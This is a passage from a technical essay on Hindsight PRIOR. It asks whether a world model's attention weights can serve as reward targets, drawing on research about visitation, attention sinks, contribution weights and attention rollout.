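A reward prior sets a target for each step, so it uses the weights 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22 and not the totals of 0.44 and 0.56. The consequence follows from the attention formula and is not a result that Ildiz and colleagues or Verma and Metcalf report. For two states $a$ and $b$ in the same clip, the ratio of the per-step weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b} = e^{z_{ia} - z_{ib}}$$

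which contains no visit count. More visits to any state lower all the weights in the clip, because the weights must still sum to 1, but the ratios stay the same. Under Hindsight PRIOR's rule, two visits to state 1 produce two targets of 0.22 times the return, and the learned reward for state 1 moves towards that single value.

If total attention followed visitation exactly, every step would have the same weight. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed that uniform version, so its advantage must come from the ways in which its weights depart from visitation. (The simulated robots almost never return to exactly the same state, so visitation there has to mean visits to similar states.)

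PRIOR's world model has a single layer and head, so it is close to the case in the derivation. For its per-step weights to be proportional to visit counts, $e^{z_{ik}}$ would have to be proportional to $N_k$. Total attention would then grow with the square of the count. In the corridor example, each corridor step would have ten times the weight of the key step, and the corridor would get 98 per cent of the attention. PRIOR therefore relies on training to give frequently visited states higher scores.

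### How training changes the scores

Tian and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that learns to predict the next item in a long sequence. They distinguished common items, which occur before several different next items, from distinct items, which occur before only one. All attention scores start at zero, so attention at first matches how often each item occurs. Training then raises the scores of distinct items and, if there is only one common item, lowers its score. The proof assumes that the output layer learns much faster than the attention layer and that sequences with different next items have little in common.

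The corridor histories are too similar to meet that last condition, but they show why the scores move this way. The corridor steps look the same whether the door is about to open or stay shut, and only the key step differs. Shifting weight from the corridor to the key therefore improves the prediction, even though the agent spent ten times as long in the corridor.

Frequency still matters among distinct items. For two such items that occur before the same next item, let $\rho$ be the total attention on the more frequent one divided by the total attention on the other. Tian and colleagues show that $\rho^2 - 1$ grows by a factor that depends on how much training has raised the more frequent item's score. If that item is twice as frequent and the factor reaches 5, $\rho^2 - 1$ goes from 3 to 15, so $\rho$ goes from 2 to 4. Each occurrence of the more frequent item then has twice the attention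 weight of an occurrence of the other.

This supports something close to PRIOR's premise, which Verma and Metcalf stated in terms of how often states occur together. But here attention depends on how often a state occurs before a particular outcome, and a state that is frequent before every outcome loses attention.

Two later papers also link what attention layers learn to frequency. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) reports that more frequent items had higher attention scores in a model trained to sort sequences into two classes. The learned vectors also favoured items that were frequent in one class, so frequency was again tied to an outcome. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) trained a three-layer attention model on simple stories and compared its parameters with a prediction from statistics of the text, such as which word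 tends to follow which. The cosine similarity between the two was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This suggests that training stores information about which items go together, although the comparison used parameters rather than attention weights.

The training algorithm also affects which items get attention. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues with 30 items, plain gradient descent concentrated attention on the most frequent distinct items. With Adam, a common alternative, attention fell on different subsets of the distinct items depending on the learning rate. Item frequencies were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference.

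In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found almost no relation between a word's frequency and the attention it received in BERT, a twelve-layer language model from 2018. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model, averaged each word's attention weight over all heads, and compared it with the word's frequency rank in the training text. The rank correlation was 0.06. When they excluded punctuation and special markers, it was 0.28, which means that rarer words got slightly more attention. Because these are frequencies in the training text, not counts within a passage, the result is relevant to the scores but not to the $N_k$ in the formula.

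### Position and depth

When a model uses position information, the total attention to a state no longer follows its visit count, even in a single layer. Ildiz and colleagues extend their formula to this case by weighting each visit by a factor that depends on its position. For the history 1, 2, 1, suppose these factors are 1, 2 and 4, so that later steps count for more. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the attention weights are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. The two visits to state 1 now have different weights, and a reward prior would give them different targets. Hindsight PRIOR's world model is a Transformer-XL, which uses position information.

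Two visits to the same state can also have different key vectors in later layers, because these layers mix information from other steps into each vector.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, use Markov chains in a different sense from Ildiz and colleagues. They study image models and treat input positions as the chain's states and attention weights as the probabilities of jumping between them. They measure a position's importance by the long-run share of time the chain spends there, which they call TokenRank. These visits occur within the attention map, so TokenRank does not measure how often an agent visited a state. It does capture indirect attention, which a single row of an attention map misses. If step 12 attends mainly to step 9, and step 9 mainly to step 3, repeated jumps from step 12 also lead to step 3.

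### When the current state is enough

In a fully observed Markov environment, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A perfect world model can give older states no attention weight, or it can give them some weight as long as the rest of the network keeps them from affecting its predictions. Both versions predict equally well, so the prediction task doesn't determine the weights on older states. Those weights can depend on the network's starting values, its design or the optimizer.

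In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 1,024 zeros and ones from a Markov chain that switched from 0 to 1 with probability 0.2 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.3. The model learned the correct probabilities. A transformer adds the output of its attention layer to the vector for the current step. In this model, the attention output was about 1 per cent of the size of that sum, averaged over five runs. The attention weights still summed to 1, but they had almost no effect on the predictions.

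In another case, the model's predictions did match how often each state was visited, because training had failed. The switching probabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, and the input and output layers shared parameters. After a 0, the model predicted a 1 with probability 0.38, the chain's long-run share of ones, instead of the correct 0.5. Makkuva and colleagues prove that training can get stuck at such solutions, which ignore both the past and the current state, when the switching probabilities add up to more than 1 and the layers share parameters. Without the sharing, the model learned the correct probability.

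This argument doesn't apply in tasks where the model needs the history, for example because the agent can't see the key or the environment is unfamiliar.

### Heads that count transitions

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on sequences that each came from a new, randomly drawn Markov chain, mostly with two or three states. To predict well, the model had to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. If state $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before the current step and state $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate of the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ in a chain with $k$ states is $(c_{ij} + 1)/(N_i + k)$.

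A two-layer transformer came close to this optimum. Its first layer attended to the previous position, adding a record of the previous state to each step's vector. Its second layer then attended to steps whose recorded previous state matched the current state, which are the steps that immediately followed earlier visits to it.

The table shows an idealized example for the history A, B, A, B, A, A, B, A, with both heads attending from the last position. The average in the last row follows Hindsight PRIOR, which averages over layers.

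| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| First-layer weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second-layer weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 |

State A was followed by B three times and by A once, so the second layer puts 75 per cent of its attention on B, even though A accounts for five of the eight visits. The best estimate of the probability that B comes next is slightly lower, at 4/6 or 67 per cent. The head counts transitions from A by adding up the value vectors of the matching steps, so no single weight contains the count. With eight matching steps instead of four, each weight would fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

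A reward prior that used the averaged weights would assign 62.5 per cent of the return to position 7. Most of that share comes from a first-layer head that always attends to the previous position, whatever state is there.

For a time during training, the model of Edelman and colleagues predicted from visit counts alone. In the simplified model they use to explain this, equal attention to every step produces such predictions. Performance then improved quickly as the transition-counting heads formed. Training went faster on chains where visit counts gave no useful information, which suggests that the simpler strategy had slowed learning. A one-layer transformer never reached the correct solution.

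In this task, predictions followed visitation only while the model still predicted poorly, as in the failed run of Makkuva and colleagues. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. A world model in reinforcement learning has only the agent's own experience to learn from, so it may stay in this phase longer or never leave it.

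### From visits to reward

Even an exact measure of visitation helps set rewards only if frequently visited states should get more reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, gives one reason to think they should. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses better trajectories more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}}$ when the environment has no randomness. For a single choice between options, an option's reward is then the logarithm of how often the demonstrator picks it, plus a constant. An option chosen 70 per cent of the time therefore has a reward about 1.95 higher than one chosen 10 per cent of the time, because ln 7 ≈ 1.95.

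PRIOR's loss has the same form. If its per-step weights were proportional to visit counts, the loss would be zero when each reward equalled a constant plus the logarithm of the count. Such rewards would make sense if the visits came from an expert making one-step choices, but PRIOR's visits come from the policy in training, which may be far from expert.

Over longer tasks, the maximum-entropy method raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than a policy trained on the current reward would, so here too a high visit count alone is not enough. If every policy has to spend ten steps in a corridor, those visits are no evidence that the corridor is rewarding.

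The preference loss already makes a similar comparison. If each state or event has its own reward $r_k$, the effect of that reward on the log-probability of the recorded preference is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(1 \succ 2)}{\partial r_k} = (1 - P)\,\big(N^1_k - N^2_k\big)$$

where $P$ is short for $P(1 \succ 2)$, and $N^1_k$ and $N^2_k$ are the visit counts in the preferred and the rejected clip. The successful trajectory in the corridor example has ten corridor steps and the failure has eleven. If all rewards start at zero, $P$ is 0.5, so the first update pushes the rewards for the key and the opening door up by 0.5 each (times the learning rate) and those for the corridor and the shut door down by 0.5. A prior that favoured frequent states would push the corridor's reward up instead.

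Raw counts work when a good policy can stay in a rewarding state. Suppose an agent crosses an 8 × 8 board from corner to corner, which takes 14 moves, and then remains at the goal. In a record of 100 states, the goal takes up 86. If the episode ends on arrival, the same policy visits the goal once, as often as each of the other 14 cells on its path. The reward function could be the same in both versions, but the counts single out the goal only when the agent stays there. Counts also can't show that a state is dangerous, because a good policy visits a cliff edge as rarely as an irrelevant corner.

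When visitation is the right quantity, it can be measured more simply than with attention. PRIOR's board has 64 cells, so a table of 64 counters would give exact counts. Verma and Metcalf point out that counts are only approximate when there are many states, but attention is also approximate.

Pseudo-counts extend counting to large state spaces. They use a density model, which estimates how likely each state is to occur. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a state under this model, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that state once more. The pseudo-count is

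$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1 - \rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For a state seen 3 times in 10 steps, plain counting gives $\rho$ = 3/10 and $\rho'$ = 4/11, and the pseudo-count formula returns 3. With a learned density model, a new state can get a positive count because it resembles familiar ones, so the result depends on which states the model treats as similar. But unlike attention, a pseudo-count doesn't depend on the choice of layer or head, or on which future state a world model is predicting.

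Researchers usually use visit counts to encourage exploration, by giving agents a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, which is the reverse of PRIOR's aim. Replacing PRIOR's attention weights with visit counts would directly test the reasoning behind PRIOR. If the prior is useful because it reflects visitation, counts should work at least as well. If attention worked better, the benefit would have to come from something else in the weights.

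## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large effect

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that a world model's attention weights identify the steps its predictions depend on. But a head's output is $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, so the effect of a past step depends on its weight $\alpha_t$, its value vector $v_t$, the value vectors of the other steps, and what the rest of the network does with the sum.

### Short, long and opposing value vectors

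The table shows a head that looks back over three steps, with invented numbers. Its output is (−0.02, 0.5).

| | First corridor step | Key step | Last corridor step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Weight × value vector | (0.08, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Length of that product | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contribution weight | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

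The first corridor step gets 80 per cent of the attention, but its value vector is so short that it adds less to the output than either of the other two steps. Almost the whole output comes from the key step, which gets 10 per cent of the attention.

Value vectors can also cancel. If two steps have weights of 0.45 each and value vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and a third has a weight of 0.1 and the value vector (0, 1), the output is (0, 0.1). The first two steps receive 90 per cent of the attention but together contribute nothing to the output. Each still affects it individually, because zeroing the second step's value vector would change the output to (1.35, 0.1).

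The last row of the table is a score that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed to take length and direction into account. It measures how much of the output comes from step $t$, along the output's own direction:

$$c_t = \frac{o \cdot \alpha_t v_t}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_t \times \frac{\|v_t\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, v_t)$$

Here $o$ is the output, $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector, and the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In a real model, each head applies one more learned table to its output, and $v_t$ stands for the value vector after that table is applied.

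Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed these scores in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the items are tokens (words or parts of words). For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in contribution, and the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8 per cent.

### Attention sinks

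The first token differs because it is usually an attention sink. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no past step is useful to it, and putting them on a position with a very short value vector has little effect on the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, calls this a widely discussed explanation. The sinks it lists include the first token in large language models, separator tokens in older models such as BERT, and background patches in image models.

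Suppose a head responds to keys, and the history so far consists of ten corridor steps with identical value vectors of length 1. If all ten have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds a vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with keys. Training can prevent this by giving the first step a score of 6 and a value vector of length 0.05. The first step then gets a weight of 0.98, but the head's output has a length of at most about 0.07. When a key appears with a score of 10, it gets a weight of 0.98, so the head still responds to it.

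Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head can switch itself off through a single sink only if the sink's value vector is short. If the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, the output is at most $\delta$ long and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If the sink gets 90 per cent of the weight, the output is zero and $V = 1$, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.11. In the runs tested, a single head trained to output zero for some random inputs and copy the others learned a sink with a value vector near zero.

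A sink gets its weight from its key vector, which can be unrelated to its content. Zhang, Martin and colleagues showed this for models that answer questions about pictures in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026). Such models have a sink in the text, often the first token, and many also have sinks in the image. In four of these models, they replaced the key vectors of eight random image tokens with the text sink's key vector. The eight tokens then took 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image, although their value vectors had not changed. With random key vectors of the same length, they took at most 9 per cent.

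### Share of attention and share of output

Zhang and colleagues count an image token as a visual sink if it lies outside the object the question is about and gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention within the image were spread evenly. Seven of their ten models had strong visual sinks. For the layer where the sinks were strongest, the table gives their share of attention within the image, the length of their combined contribution divided by the length of the whole output, and the cosine between the outputs with and without them.

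| Model | Share of image attention | Contribution ÷ output | Cosine without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models the sinks receive much attention but add little to the output. The first two columns exaggerate this gap because one gives a share of the attention within the image, while the other concerns the whole output, including the text. The text sink receives a large part of the total attention. When Zhang and colleagues edited the visual sinks' key vectors so that they no longer resembled the text sink's, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points on average over the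 layers measured. That rise is probably closer than the within-image figure to the share the visual sinks had held.

The effect of this edit on the answers is stronger evidence. The edit changed accuracy in the four models by at most three points, even though it changed their attention maps a lot. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but was there in 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards.

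The Gemma 4 family is the exception, because its visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the output in their layers. The ratio can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel theirs. Most Gemma 4 layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink is too far back to fall within it. When smaller images let the whole prompt fit in the window, attention to the strongest image token fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these tokens stand in for an out-of-reach text sink, though the smaller images were also coarser, which could have contributed to the drop. An attention map alone would not distinguish Gemma 4's sinks from those in the other models, which contribute almost nothing to the output.

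### Inert, suppressing or informative

The text sink is harder to dismiss, because it supplied 38 to 66 per cent of the output's length in the four models without this window. Its share can be large despite its short value vector because a head that attends mostly to the sink also has a short output.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the value vector of the first token in five language models from the LLaMA, Mistral and first-generation Gemma families. Its typical length was 0.05 to 0.30 times the median in the same head, which fits the idea that sinks switch heads off. But the vector also tended to point away from the other value vectors, with a median cosine between −0.1 and −0.2.

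Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same opposition in LLaMA-3.1-8B and argue that sinks actively suppress other content. Many tokens have small weights and similar value vectors, so their contributions add up in one direction, and the sink's contribution partly cancels them. For example, suppose the other tokens' value vectors average (0.45, 0) and the sink's is (−0.09, 0.18), with length about 0.2. With a weight of 0.75 on the sink and 0.25 on the other tokens, the output is (0.045, 0.135). If the sink's value vector were zero, the output would be (0.1125, 0). The sink therefore cancels 60 per cent of the other tokens' contribution and adds 0.135 at right angles to it.

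Shrinking the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse. The vector is therefore useful, but the experiment can't show that suppression is the reason, because removing any constant the network depends on would also make predictions worse.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, describe the sink's value vector as a constant bias that attention adds to every token's output. They removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with an average weight of 0.76 on the sink improved accuracy on one part of a hallucination test by 0.9 per cent, while removing one with an average weight of 0.78 reduced it by 3.4 per cent. These are two of the more extreme cases, but they show that attention to a sink does not make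 a head redundant.

Yoo and colleagues also set the largest entry of the sink's key vector to zero, which removed most of the attention to it. Accuracy on a video benchmark fell from 54 to 49 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 52 to 38 per cent in another model. They conclude that the sink's key vector carries meaningful information. A simpler explanation is that no remaining position could receive the weight without disrupting the output. When Zhang and colleagues removed visual sinks, the weight could go to the text sink, and the answers hardly changed.

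The disagreement may arise partly because people are describing different heads. In DINOv2-G, an image model, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. Sinks in the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in the second group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position.

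They then changed the sinks' value vectors in pretrained image models. In the first group, replacing a sink's value vector with zero or with another sink's value vector made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector disrupted the model. In the second group, zeroing the value vector had a clear effect. Using another sink's value vector had a much smaller effect than using an ordinary one, which suggests that part of what these sinks add is shared across sinks rather than specific to their position.

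A constant stored at step 1 can be essential to the network while the state at step 1 is irrelevant. Deleting the step would then make the state look important, but replacing the state with a different one would not. A test of whether a past state matters therefore has to replace the state as well as delete the step.

### Information that moves between positions

After the first layer, the vector at a position can also contain information about other steps. Suppose the history consists of a key step, a corridor step and a door step, and the model makes its prediction at the door step. In layer 1, the corridor step puts a weight of 0.9 on the key step and 0.1 on itself, while the door step attends only to itself. In layer 2, the door step puts a weight of 0.9 on the corridor step and 0.1 on itself. Information about the key then reaches the door step through the corridor step.

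Hindsight PRIOR uses only the weights from the last position. Averaged over the two layers, these are 0 for the key step, 0.45 for the corridor step and 0.55 for the door step. The key step gets no reward, even if the prediction depends on it.

The residual connection can also let information bypass attention, because it carries the current step's own vector forward and adds the attention output to it. In the one-layer model of Makkuva and colleagues, the weights only show how the network divided the 1 per cent that came from attention. Further layers then transform the vector at each position separately, and attention maps don't show these transformations.

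### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three steps have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. If weights measured importance, the third step would be irrelevant under the first set and the only one that mattered under the second. Later layers receive only the output, so they behave the same either way. Here the weights are not identifiable, meaning that the output does not determine them.

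This happens whenever we can find changes $\delta_t$ to the weights, not all zero, that leave both their sum and the output as they were:

$$\sum_t \delta_t = 0, \qquad \sum_t \delta_t v_t = 0$$

Attention weights can change without changing the output if the changes sum to zero and the value vectors, weighted by those changes, also sum to zero. If value vectors have $d$ entries, these conditions give $d + 1$ linear equations, so with more than $d + 1$ items a nonzero solution always exists. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. A 50-step clip with a state and an action at each step has 100 items. If the value vectors had 64 entries, there would be at least 100 − 65 = 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

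The actual weights are still meaningful, because the head computed its output with them and its query and key vectors may be unable to produce most of the alternative weights. But a reward prior requires one correct division of the return over the steps, and here many divisions describe the same output equally well.

### Steps that resemble each other

Nearly identical states split the attention weight between them. Suppose one view of the key has a score of 2 (exponential 7.39), and the exponentials of all the other steps add up to 5. The view gets a weight of 7.39/12.39 = 0.60. If the agent looks at the key for three steps instead, each view gets 0.27, for a total of 0.82. Successive states in a robot simulation often differ very little, so the weight on one important moment can spread over many steps.

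Removing one step at a time doesn't solve this problem. With one of the three views gone, the other two still get 0.75 of the attention and supply the same information, so the prediction hardly changes and each view looks unimportant. Adding up attention over similar steps, or removing them as a group, would better show how much they matter, but someone has to decide which steps count as similar.

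### Corrected scores and what they still miss

The simplest correction, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. In the opening example, the first corridor step then ranks last instead of first. But this correction ignores the vectors' direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both get high scores.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector reduces attention sinks but does not always remove them. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in about half of the heads of Gemma-7B and 60 per cent of those of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the token with the largest product was most often the first one. This can happen even when the first token's value vector is short. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.2 gives 0.18, which is more than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1.

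Contribution weights add direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report the average score of the first token over all layers of three LLaMA models.

| Score of the first token | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weight × length | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Contribution weight | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The paper says that adding direction reduces the first token's score further, but in the smallest model it increases the score. The figures for the other two models are identical to three decimals, which may be a copying mistake. All three models still support the main point that the first token's attention weight is far larger than its contribution.

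To test which score is most faithful, they ranked the tokens in four language models by each score, set the value vectors of either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Of all the scores, contribution weights led to the most damage when the highest-ranked tokens were removed and the least when the lowest-ranked were removed. Plain attention weights generally did worst in both tests.

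This result depends on the decision to protect sinks from removal in the main test. Without that protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. By the test's own rule, that would make attention weights the most faithful score for the top-ranked tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a distortion, since sinks have no meaning as words. That is reasonable if the aim is to find important content, but the main test therefore compares the scores only on tokens that are not sinks.

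A step can also have a contribution weight of zero and still affect the output. If two steps add (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the output is (0, 1). The first step's contribution is at right angles to the output, so its contribution weight is 0 and the other step's is 1. But zeroing the first step's value vector changes the output to (−1, 1).

Because contribution weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions in a layer, they could replace attention weights in Hindsight PRIOR's targets without changing the return. Some steps would then get targets with the opposite sign to the return, which attention weights can't produce. But a negative contribution weight only means that a step opposes the layer's output, which needn't mean that the agent did something harmful.

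Neither correction follows information from layer to layer. Attention rollout does, by multiplying the attention maps of successive layers. To represent the residual connection, the usual version first averages each map $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself:

$$\tilde A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2 \tilde A_1$$

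In the example where information about the key travels through the corridor step, rollout raises the key's weight at the door step from zero to 0.20. The corridor gets 0.25 and the door step itself gets 0.55.

Rollout's equal split between attention and bypass is a guess. In the model by Makkuva and colleagues, a split of 1 to 99 would have been closer. Rollout also ignores value vectors, which makes sinks a serious problem. Suppose every position after the first puts 0.7 of its weight on the first in every layer. With the equal split, each layer moves 0.35 of the remaining weight there, and none of it leaves, because the first position can only attend to itself when the model masks the future. The first position has 58 per cent of the rollout score after two layers and 92 per cent after six, compared with 70 per cent in a plain average over layers.

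### A sink at the first step of a clip

Hindsight PRIOR averages attention weights over layers, which counts every layer equally, however little its attention adds. Suppose one layer puts 0.7 of its weight on the first step and adds a vector of length 0.1, while another puts 0.6 on the key step and adds a vector of length 2. If neither layer puts any weight on the other's step, the averages are 0.35 for the first step and 0.30 for the key step. The first step then gets the highest reward, even though the layer attending to it adds a vector only one-twentieth as long.

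If all layers put 0.7 on the first step of a 50-step clip and spread the rest evenly, a return of 10 gives the first step a target of 7 and every other step a target of 0.06. If clips start at random points, so that a given state is equally likely to occur anywhere in a clip, that state gets a target of 7 in one clip out of 50 and 0.06 in the rest. Its average target is 0.2, the same as under uniform weights. The reward function learns a single value per state and action, so the large first-step weight would add noise to training but would not favour any state in the long run. Hindsight PRIOR would then behave like its uniform version, which did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better.

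If every clip starts at the beginning of an episode, the starting states always get the large target. The reward function would then assign higher reward to states that resemble the start, and an agent could collect that reward by staying where it is. The prior would encourage this error, although the preference loss would counteract it.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector would help only partly. If the value vector of the first step, the sink, is a tenth as long as the others, that step's share of the corrected weights is 0.07/0.37, or 19 per cent, which is still about eleven times the share of any other step.

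The measurements above come from language and image models, but the cause applies to any transformer with softmax attention. It may apply strongly to the simulated robots, because the current state and action nearly determine the next state, so a head that attends to earlier steps can often add little. Such a head could also put its weight on the current step, so a sink need not form at the first step.

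Detecting an attention sink in a clip would need different criteria from those used for language models. Su and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a token as a sink if it gets many times the average attention, such as 1,000 times. In a clip of 100 items, no item can get more than 100 times the average, so none could meet that threshold. It would be better to check whether the first position keeps its weight when the clip starts from a different state, and to measure the length of its value vector.

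Verma and Metcalf don't report either, but one of their ablations tested the variant with the second softmax. That softmax would have flattened a strong sink, yet the variant performed about as well as the original. So either their world model had no strong sink at the first step or the sink did little harm.

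## What attention maps of world models and agents show

Researchers who publish attention maps of world models and agents usually report that the largest weights fall on steps that make sense for the task. The table lists three such maps, none of which came with a measurement of how well the weights reflect each step's importance.

| Map | What the model predicts | What the map covers | Where the weight fell |
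|---|---|---|---|
| Robine and colleagues, Assault | Next state, reward and discount | One imagined trajectory, one row per layer | Current action, last three states, past rewards |
| Verma and Metcalf, Montezuma's Revenge | Next state | One jump, one row per layer | Point from which the character jumps |
| Chen and colleagues, Key-to-Door | Next action and return | One successful episode, layer and head not named | Steps near the key and the door |

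### Recent states in Assault

The map from Assault, an Atari shooting game, covers an imagined trajectory, meaning that the world model generated the states itself. The map suggests that the model needs only the last few states to continue its own predictions, but it doesn't show how the model processes states from a real game.

Robine and colleagues also made the map with attention rollout instead of showing raw attention weights. The usual version of rollout gives half of each layer's weight to the position that makes the prediction, which here is the current action, the last item in the input. Some of the current action's prominence therefore comes from the method. Whatever the model has learned, the action keeps at least 50 per cent of the score after one layer, 25 after two and 12.5 after three.

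The weight on past rewards is hard to interpret because the model uses the same internal vector to predict the next state, the reward and the discount, and past rewards may help with only one of these predictions. The weight on three states is also ambiguous. Each state in this model contains several video frames, so neighbouring states overlap and can split the weight between them.

Hindsight PRIOR's version of this model doesn't take rewards as input or stack frames, and the method uses the attention weights directly, without rollout. The Assault map is therefore weak evidence about the weights that Hindsight PRIOR turns into reward targets.

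Robine and colleagues also published average maps for whole games, along with one for a single step of Freeway. Averages protect against an unrepresentative example, but they can hide which states matter. Suppose one important state in a 16-step history always gets a weight of 0.6, and the other 15 share the remaining 0.4. If the important state is equally likely to be at any position, the average map shows 0.0625 everywhere. Averaging by position can show that a model favors recent steps, but not that it favors states containing a particular object, such as a key.

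### A jump and a key

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Verma and Metcalf carried out a manoeuvre they already knew, a jump from a platform to a rope, and then looked at the attention weights on past states and actions. They wanted to know whether the model attends to the whole history even when the current state is enough, and whether that attention correlates with critical events. They answered both questions by inspection. They also looked at two MetaWorld tasks, Window Open and Door Open, but printed only the map of the jump for this analysis. They don't explain how they combined the attention heads within each layer.

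The launch point is a plausible place for the attention weight. If the character can't steer in mid-air, the launch determines where it lands, and a model that can't infer the direction of flight from the current image has to use earlier ones. The launch would then be important for prediction. The map can't show whether the launch deserves reward, because that depends on what the player wants to do in the temple.

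The Key-to-Door map comes from Decision Transformer, which is a policy, not a world model. For this test, Chen and colleagues modified it to also predict the return. Its attention peaked near the steps where the agent picked up the key and reached the door, which they took as a sign that the model had linked states to reward. This is better evidence than the jump because the task determines which events are critical, so nobody had to choose them after seeing the map.

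The same model's output provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues plotted the predicted probability of reward over the course of an episode, averaged separately for three kinds of outcome, and found that it changed as events occurred. The prediction therefore depends on those events, or on something in the states that reveals them. This doesn't show that the attention weights have the right sizes, which a method that divides up reward needs.

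### Choosing among thousands of maps

Choosing which attention map to use is much harder with video models. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) describes DINO-world, a model trained on about 66 million web videos. The model divides each frame into patches and predicts each patch of the next frame from all patches of the earlier frames. At a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, a frame has 256 patches, so the prediction of the last frame in an eight-frame clip can draw on 1,792 patches from the seven earlier frames. The full-size model has 40 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 960 attention maps of 1,792 weights for each predicted patch, and 245,760 maps for the whole frame.

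A printed figure can only show a selection or an average of these maps. To estimate from the weights how much one past frame mattered, a researcher would have to add up the weights on its patches and then decide how to combine them across heads, layers and predicted patches. Different choices could produce different rankings of the frames.

Baldassarre and colleagues also tested the value of past frames without using attention weights. In one test, the model used four frames of a street scene to predict which object each part of the image would belong to half a second later. It scored 55.1 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Copying the last frame scored 39.7, so the model did more with the past frames than copy the latest one. When they moved the input frames further back in time, the predictions got worse, and they became inaccurate as the gap approached one second.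 This shows that recent frames matter, but not which ones matter most, because the test treats them as a group.

### What the maps leave untested

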